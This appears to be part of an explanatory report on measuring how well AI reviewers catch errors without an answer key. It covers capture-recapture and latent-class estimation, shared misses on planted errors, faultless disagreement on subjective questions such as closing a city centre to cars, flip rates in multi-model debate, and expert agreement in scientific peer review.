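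Their method needs many documents. In a simulation with 100 documents averaging 10 errors each, and reviewers that caught 40% and 70%, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 2.5 errors. The estimate also depends on the assumption about how errors occur. Long or careless papers probably contain more errors, which increases the covariance. If the number of errors varies between papers with a variance twice its mean, the formula gives half the true average.

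### How far AI reviewers miss the same errors

The assumption that reviewers miss errors independently is testable with planted errors, because the tester knows what all of them missed. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models inside the same reviewing system on 24 papers:

| Model | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.6% |
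| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33.0% |

Together, the six models caught 83.3% of the errors; all six missed the other 16.7%. If they had missed errors independently, the share missed by all six would be the product of their miss rates, 0.7%, so the actual share is about 24 times as high. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that using all six raised the catch rate by 11.7 percentage points over the best single model, which is a useful gain but far less than independent reviewers would achieve.

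Some of the shared misses may not be real errors. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. If the whole benchmark had the same proportions and no model flagged any of the invalid or ambiguous ones, these could account for all the shared misses. It seems more likely that the models flagged at least some of the ambiguous ones. If only the clearly invalid 5% were excluded, the six models together would still have missed about 12% of the real errors. Checking the errors that every model missed would show how many are real.

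The models may also have missed the same errors because of their instructions. All six worked through the papers passage by passage with the same list of checks, and all were instructed to skip certain kinds of problem. Varying the instructions as well as the model might therefore make the reviewers' misses more independent.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared where different reviewers commented, dividing the number of paragraphs that all sources commented on by the number that any source did. This ratio was 0.316 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the four cheaper models taken as one group. It was 0.230 between human reviewers and three AI systems. Both commented on about 7 of the same paragraphs per paper, while only people commented on another 9 and only the AI systems on another 15.

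This low overlap does not mean that the reviewers find errors independently. Two comments on the same paragraph can concern different problems, and either comment can be mistaken. People and AI systems also tended to comment on different things. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those in the group about novelty and other paper-wide matters. Capture-recapture would estimate about 49 problem paragraphs per paper from the paragraph counts, but that number would reflect these differences in focus and any false alarms, as well as errors that everyone missed.

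### Latent-class models

A latent-class model estimates catch rates and false-alarm rates from patterns of agreement among reviewers, without anyone checking the flags. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method of this kind in 1979 for clinicians and other observers who make mistakes. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published another for medical tests in 1980.

The model treats each decision as belonging to one of two hidden classes, "wrong" or "right". Reviewer *j* flags wrong decisions at a rate *c*ⱼ and right ones at a rate *a*ⱼ. The main assumption is that, within each class, one reviewer's flag says nothing about whether another reviewer flags the same decision. With three reviewers, the share of decisions that all three flag is then

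$$P(\text{all flag}) = e\,c_1c_2c_3 + (1-e)\,a_1a_2a_3$$

where *e* is the error rate. Similar equations apply to every other pattern, such as flags from the first two reviewers but not the third.

Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The patterns' shares add up to 100%, so they give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the error rate plus a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for each reviewer. Two reviewers give only three numbers for five unknowns, so the model has no single solution. Hui and Walter showed that two reviewers are enough if they examine two sets of questions with different error rates, and if each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same on both sets. That gives six numbers for six unknowns.

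Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of the 50 wrong decisions and flag 10% of the 950 right ones. On average, their flags would look like this:

| Number of flags | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10.8 | 0.95 | 11.75 | 92% |
| Two | 21.6 | 25.65 | 47.25 | 46% |
| One | 14.4 | 230.85 | 245.25 | 6% |
| None | 3.2 | 692.55 | 695.75 | 0.5% |

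The tester sees only the totals and which reviewers raised the flags. Each reviewer flags 12.5% of all decisions, so if their flags were independent, all three would flag the same decision about 2 times in 1,000. They do so about 12 times in 1,000. In the model, this extra agreement comes from a class of decisions that all three tend to flag.

Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a rough guess about which decisions are wrong, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each reviewer's catch and false-alarm rates from that guess, uses those rates to recalculate how likely each decision is to be wrong, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With enough decisions that fit the assumptions, it would recover the 5% error rate, the 60% catch rates and the 10% false-alarm rates. The tester also has to assume that reviewers flag wrong decisions more often than right ones, because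 otherwise the results could have the two classes reversed.

But the hidden class may not consist of errors. Suppose the system made no errors, but 50 of its correct decisions look suspicious, perhaps because the answers are unusual. If each reviewer independently flags 60% of these and 10% of the others, the totals are the same as in the table. The model would still estimate 50 errors and a catch rate of 60%, although every flag is a false alarm.

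The model can also miss errors that all the reviewers fail to recognise. Suppose the 50 errors in the table are real, but all three reviewers treat another 50 like correct decisions, each flagging only 10% of them. Each reviewer now catches 35 of 100 errors, but the totals are again the same, so the model's estimate is still 60%. AI reviewers with similar training data may well share such blind spots. The six models' shared misses on planted errors also suggest this, although invalid errors and common instructions may explain part of that result.

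Statisticians have extended latent-class models to allow for correlated mistakes among reviewers. These versions add unknowns, so they need more reviewers, further assumptions or some gold answers. More reviewers do not help if they all miss the same errors.

A small audit can test the assumption. In the table, the model predicts that about 11 of the 12 decisions with three flags are wrong. If experts check those 12 and find no errors, the hidden class is something other than wrong decisions. The model also predicts about one error in a random sample of 200 decisions that nobody flagged. If there are 50 further errors that the reviewers flag only as often as right decisions, the sample should contain about 11 errors. The two checks together need only 212 gold answers.

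## Subjective questions and the missing notion of a wrong decision

Audits, planted errors and capture-recapture all rely on each question having a correct answer, even if nobody has written it down. Some questions people ask AI systems have no correct answer. For example, a city council might ask a model whether to close the city centre to cars, and people may disagree about that however much they know about traffic.

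### Three reasons for a missing gold answer

A tester may lack a gold answer because nobody has recorded it, because it depends on a rule that nobody has stated, or because no answer is correct. Three questions about the same city show the difference:

| Question | Why there is no gold answer | What would supply one |
|---|---|---|
| Did fewer cars enter the centre this year than last year? | Nobody has checked | An audit |
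| Does the plan for closing the centre give disabled people adequate access? | Nobody has defined "adequate" | A fixed rubric |
| Should the city close its centre to cars? | Informed people can disagree without anyone being mistaken | Nothing |

Somebody could answer the question about the number of cars by reading the traffic counters. Until somebody does, a reviewer's catch rate on such questions has a definite value that the tester doesn't know.

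Nobody can check an answer to the question about access without a rule. If the council required a disabled parking space within 100 metres of every public building, anyone with a map could check the plan. A limit of 50 metres might lead to the opposite answer. The share of faulty notes by AI scribes also depended on the review standard. A catch rate on such questions is meaningful only if the tester also reports the rule.

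Neither remedy works for the question of whether to close the centre. An audit would only collect more opinions. A rubric could require closure if pollution would fall by at least 20% and shops would lose less than 5% of their trade, but it would settle only whether the plan meets those thresholds. A shopkeeper who rejects the thresholds has not made a mistake. If the council has adopted them as policy, a tester can reasonably score decisions against them, as long as the report calls the result compliance with the policy.

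A tester can't tell from disagreement alone which kind of question they have. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that people's labels can differ because of both error and legitimate differences of view. Collecting more labels doesn't always help. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, which sounds like a question of fact. People kept disagreeing as more ratings were collected, and random slips could not explain all of the disagreement.

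### Faultless disagreement

Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks that Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the two artists' work well and have thought about it enough. Each may have exactly the view she ought to have, so that changing her mind would be a mistake.

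Kölbel takes most of his examples from matters of taste but lists moral value as another candidate. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, describes two friends who disagree about whether eating meat is morally permissible. The question about cars is similar, because it requires weighing clean air against convenience and trade.

A short argument seems to show that such disagreements are impossible:

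1. One person believes a claim and another believes its negation.
2. Either the claim or its negation is true.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. One of the two people has therefore made a mistake.

Kölbel replies by changing the third premise. In his view, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective, and people can have different perspectives on whether sardines are tasty. Their perspectives can't differ in this way on how many chairs are in a room, so a disagreement about that still means somebody is wrong.

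According to Crispin Wright, most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. A realist accepts the argument and concludes that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Hu proposes a version of a milder view, in which one side may hold a false belief without being at fault, because both sides followed the norms for forming beliefs.

Iacona, in *Faultless or Disagreement*, argues that disputes about taste are either faultless or disagreements, never both. Two wine connoisseurs compare a Barolo and a Barbaresco that cost €100 each, and each prefers a different one. They soon change the subject because each was only expressing a preference, which doesn't contradict the other's. Then a friend claims that his €0.99 boxed wine is as good as the Barolo. The connoisseurs argue with him because they think anyone with enough experience of wine would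 agree with them. This is a real disagreement, so somebody is wrong.

None of these views supplies a gold answer, so a tester doesn't have to decide between them. If Kölbel is right, a decision to close the centre can be wrong from one perspective and right from another, and the tester has no neutral reason to prefer either perspective. On Iacona's account, the model and its reviewer do not contradict each other if they are only ranking clean air and trade differently. If the realist is right, a correct answer exists, but the tester may have no way to find it. A realist who thinks careful argument could settle the matter would still have to say whose verdict counts as settling it.

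Iacona's boxed wine example shows, though, that not every question about values or taste leaves room for faultless disagreement. People who disagreed about keeping cars out of the centre would probably agree that a plan that also kept out ambulances was a mistake. Testers should therefore classify each question individually instead of calling a whole subject subjective.

### What a flip rate records

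Suppose a model decides 200 questions like the one about cars, and a group of AI reviewers can overturn each decision. The model decides that the city should close its centre to cars, and the reviewers change the answer from yes to no. They make 30 such changes, or flips, across the 200 questions, which gives a flip rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 21%.

It is tempting to call the 30 flips corrections. With an answer key, a tester could find out how many of them were. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) uses two rates for this purpose:

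$$\alpha_{\text{cor}} = P(\text{correct afterwards} \mid \text{wrong at first})$$

$$\alpha_{\text{adv}} = P(\text{wrong afterwards} \mid \text{correct at first})$$

For yes-or-no questions with an error rate *e*, the two rates combine to give the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = e\,\alpha_{\text{cor}} + (1-e)\,\alpha_{\text{adv}}$$

If the 200 questions had correct answers that nobody had recorded, the 30 flips could raise accuracy by 15 percentage points, if all were corrections, or lower it by 15 points, if all were new errors. Experts could determine the actual change by looking up those 30 answers. The question about cars has no correct answer, so no decision was "wrong at first" or "correct at first", and the quantities on the right-hand side of the formula are undefined rather than just unknown.

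With an answer key, researchers can ask whether flips improve the answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) counted how often models switched from wrong to correct answers, and from correct to wrong, when they debated exam-style questions. Switches to correct answers were at least as common in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but the difference was large enough to rule out an even split only in the main sample.

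*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports how often models changed their verdicts on moral dilemmas, which had no gold answers to check the verdicts against. When Claude and GPT debated each other, Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of the dilemmas and GPT in 3.1%. When GPT and Gemini debated, GPT changed its verdict in 0.6% and Gemini in 41.2%. These rates are equally consistent with GPT usually being right and persuading the others, or with GPT being stubborn and the others too accommodating.

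A flip rate needs a baseline even when it is used only to measure the reviewers' influence, because models also change their answers when no reviewer is involved. When *Not All Flips Are Conformity* had models reconsider their answers alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on one exam benchmark and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes to the text of a dilemma flipped 12.4% of verdicts on average, while changes to the protocol, such as moving the instructions, flipped roughly 22% to 28%.

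The tester in the example should therefore also have the model reconsider the same 200 questions without the reviewers. If the model still changes 20 decisions (10%), the reviewers may account for only about a third of the 15% flip rate.

### Why no test can start from a wrong decision

Filtering can't begin on a subjective question set, because none of the usual ways of finding wrong decisions works there. There is no answer key. Public complaints show only that people dislike a decision, which doesn't make it wrong. Disagreement between models doesn't help either, because one of two conflicting answers must be wrong only if the question has a correct answer.

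An unseeded run has the same problem. It produces 200 decisions and 30 flips, but no natural error stratum, because the tester has no basis for classifying any decision as an error. Finding no errors on 200 factual questions is some evidence that a system is accurate, but on subjective questions a report of "0 errors in 200" would be as unfounded as a report of 30.

The tester also can't seed a wrong decision by reversing one. Changing "close the centre" to "keep it open" replaces one defensible decision with another. If the reviewer then objects, it has shown that it prefers closing the centre, not that it can detect errors.

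### Substitutes for a gold answer

A tester could still fill in the answer key with something other than correct answers. The formulas for the catch rate and precision would then give numbers, but the numbers would measure something else:

| Substitute | What a "catch rate" based on it measures |
|---|---|
| Majority opinion | How often the reviewer objects when most of a particular group would |
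| Expert verdict | How often the reviewer objects when particular experts would |
| Preference ratings | How often the reviewer objects to answers that raters like less |
| Latent-class consensus | How closely the reviewer follows a tendency that the reviewers share |

The first possible key is majority opinion, which depends on who votes. Suppose that ten people from the suburbs vote 7 to 3 against closing the centre, and ten people who live there vote 7 to 3 in favour. When the reviewers changed the decision to no, they corrected an error if the suburban vote is the key, but introduced one if the residents' vote is. Combining the two panels gives a 10 to 10 tie.

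A majority key also counts ordinary differences of opinion as errors. If 60% of a panel takes the majority side on each question, a member chosen at random will have an average error rate of 40%, even if no one on the panel has made a mistake.

Agreement is often low. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites two collections of labelled text, one about emotions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, and one about hate speech, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and evaluated on combined labels may reproduce the majority's perspective, and it separates the items people agreed on from those they did not.

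The majority answer among AI models is a poor answer key even when correct answers exist. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had groups of models debate contested questions that had known answers. After twelve turns, the groups agreed on a wrong answer in 40% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. When the models reconsidered alone, they agreed on a wrong answer in 9% to 21% of cases. By the end of the debates, each group was equivalent to little more than one independent voter.

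Preference ratings show which answer people like better. If raters prefer the reviewed decision on 60% of the questions, the reviewers made the decisions more popular with those raters. Raters can prefer one answer in a pair even if both are acceptable or both contain false claims. Kamoi and colleagues consider rankings and rating scales useful for comparing whole systems but unsuitable for detecting incorrect responses.

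A latent-class model would return an error rate for the 200 questions just as it would for a set of sums. If all the reviewers tend to oppose restrictions on drivers, they will often flag the same decisions, and the model may classify those decisions as wrong. Each reviewer's estimated catch rate would then measure how consistently it opposes such restrictions.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) starts by assuming that each item *j* has a single true value *μ*ⱼ, which people's labels measure imperfectly. This assumption fails where people can hold different but equally defensible interpretations, so the paper replaces the single value with *μ*ᵢⱼ, an "individual ground truth" for person *i* on item *j*. It then separates what a person believes from how reliably that person expresses the belief. A tester with only one answer from each person can't tell the two apart. Asking again may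 reveal careless answers, but it won't show whose belief is right.

### How far experts agree

Traffic engineers know more than most people about how closing roads affects traffic, so their verdict is a good answer key for that part of the question. But they have no special authority on how much clean air is worth compared with trade, and their verdict combines that value judgment with their knowledge of traffic.

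*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often experts agreed on different kinds of judgment in scientific peer review. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human referees and the rest from three AI reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones on a three-level scale, and then judged whether those with at least some significance had sufficient evidence. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms.

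| Judgment | Criticisms rated by two experts | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (yes or no) | 908 | 85.8% |
| Significance (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% |
| Sufficiency of evidence (yes or no) | 583 | 88.0% |

Kim, Yoon and colleagues call significance the most subjective of the three judgments. They report 59.9% agreement on it, with a kappa of 0.31. That kappa implies about 42% agreement by chance alone, so the observed agreement is a modest improvement over chance.

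The two experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases, but they often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. A criticism got two ratings of its significance only if both experts called it correct, as they did for 743 of the 908. That leaves about 36 that both called incorrect and about 129 on which they split. At least one expert therefore rejected about 165 criticisms, and both rejected only 22% of these. If a tester used one expert's verdicts as the key and scored the other as a reviewer, the second expert would catch only about 36% of the criticisms marked incorrect in the key.

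Some of those 129 splits probably have a right answer. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The expert replied that the paper describes the correction in lines 489 to 496. The criticism is mistaken, as anyone can check by reading those lines.

Whether other criticisms are right depends on the standard applied. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep such information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. The criticism is reasonable by general standards of open science but not by the norms of that field. The experts made 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, and the most common weakness, with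 54 comments, was missing the norms of a field.

The choice of standard also affects which reviewer ranks higher. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of each paper's top-rated human referee (86.2% compared with 92.3%), but a larger share were correct, highly significant and well supported (60.0% compared with 48.2%). An editor who mainly wants to avoid false criticisms would prefer the human, while one who wants important criticisms might prefer GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's advantage depends heavily on ratings of significance, on which two experts agreed only about three times in five.

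The researchers also tested how well AI models rate the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on significance in 56.7% of cases, close to the 59.9% agreement between two experts. It may therefore be a cheap way to predict how an expert would rate significance, but its prediction is not a correct answer where experts legitimately differ.

Reviewers also disagree about whether to accept a paper. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kim, Yoon and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). A tester who used one committee's decisions as the answer key would count about half of the other committee's acceptances as errors. The experiments cannot show how much of the disagreement came from careless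 reading and how much from reasonable differences about which papers matter.

### Restricting a test to errors that people can judge

One way to avoid these problems is to choose tasks that don't require subjective judgments. Kamoi and colleagues did this in 2024 for their ReaLMistake benchmark, the source of the 900 expert-checked answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They ruled out ordinary text summaries, for instance, because people can reasonably differ about whether a summary includes the most important content.

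They treated four kinds of error as objective and designed tasks around these: invalid reasoning, failure to follow instructions, claims that don't fit the supplied text, and false statements of fact. In one task, a model had to write a mathematics problem that met several requirements, such as including a certain phrase or using only whole numbers. An expert can check each requirement without deciding whether the problem is good.

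The design worked well. The researchers removed only 3.8% of cases because of subjectivity or errors outside the four kinds. When three experts checked a sample, they scored an average of 95.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and catch rate. The models in the benchmark are now old, but the method of choosing tasks doesn't depend on them. However, the results cover only objective errors, so a reviewer could do well on them and still judge poorly which content a summary should include.

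Kamoi and colleagues suggest averaging several people's labels for ambiguous errors. They note that it would be hard to recruit people whose views represent the public's and to score a reviewer's yes-or-no verdict against a range of opinions. The average would also measure how many people object to an answer, not whether it is wrong.

### Plain mistakes in subjective answers

A critic could object that answers to subjective questions contain many ordinary errors. The model's case for closing the city centre may claim that another city's shops gained trade after a similar closure when they lost it. It may give the cost as 5 million euros on one page and 50 million on another. Or it may fail to mention access for disabled people when the council told the model to discuss it.

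An answer to a subjective question can still contain false facts, contradictions or breaches of a stated instruction. A tester can plant such errors, record them and score a reviewer on them in the usual way. If the reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, its catch rate on them is 75%. The tester can also check a sample of unaltered answers for natural errors of the same kinds.

But the share of these mistakes a reviewer catches doesn't measure how often it catches wrong decisions. Suppose it correctly reports that the other city's shops lost trade. The council might still close its centre for cleaner air, and people who favoured closure for that reason would not need to change their minds, since their case didn't depend on the mistaken claim. A bad decision on a factual question can also come with an argument that contains no false statements, so counting plain mistakes would not reveal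 it.

The objection is stronger when the decision depends on the mistake. Kölbel himself says that some disputes about taste involve an error. He imagines Bob, who believes that Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Seeing her picture again could change his mind, so his belief was mistaken even by his own standard.

A model's decision can fail in the same way. Suppose a model states that the city should close the centre only if shops would lose less than 5% of their trade, then recommends closure because it misreads a forecast of 15% as 1.5%. By its own rule, it should have decided against closure. A reviewer that notices the misreading has found a wrong decision, and the tester can score this. But the decision is wrong only relative to the 5% rule, so the result belongs with those from questions that need a fixed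 rubric. It doesn't show that the city should keep its centre open, because somebody with a 20% limit could accept the true forecast and still favour closure.

The tester in the flip-rate example could therefore sort the 30 flips. Perhaps in 12 of them the reviewers had pointed to a plain mistake that experts confirmed, and in 4 of those 12 the mistake had reversed the result under the model's own stated rules. The tester could report these 4 as corrections relative to those rules. The other 8 followed a real mistake but might have replaced one defensible decision with another. The remaining 18 show only that the reviewers' judgment differed from the model's.

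### What a tester can still report

For a subjective question set, the following results don't need an answer key for the decisions themselves:

- **The flip rate and its direction.** Of the 30 flips, 24 might go from yes to no and 6 from no to yes. The reviewers would then have reduced the number of yes decisions by 18, or 9 percentage points of the 200.
- **The flip rate without reviewers.** This shows how much of the change might have happened anyway.
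- **Agreement with a named group.** The tester should say who was in the group, how it was chosen and how often its members agreed with each other, and should call the result agreement instead of accuracy.
- **The match between two ranges of opinion.** *What Majority Labels Hide* describes measures that compare whole distributions of answers. If 70% of a panel favours closing the centre and the model says yes in 90% of repeated runs, the Manhattan distance between them is |0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|, or 0.4. A distance of 0 would mean that the model's answers varied in the same proportions as the panel's, which may or may not be what the council wants.
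- **The catch rate and false-alarm rate for plain mistakes.** The tester should list the kinds of mistake covered and count planted ones separately from natural ones.
- **Compliance with a stated rubric.** The tester should publish the rubric with the result, and could repeat the scoring under a second reasonable rubric to see how much the result depends on the choice.
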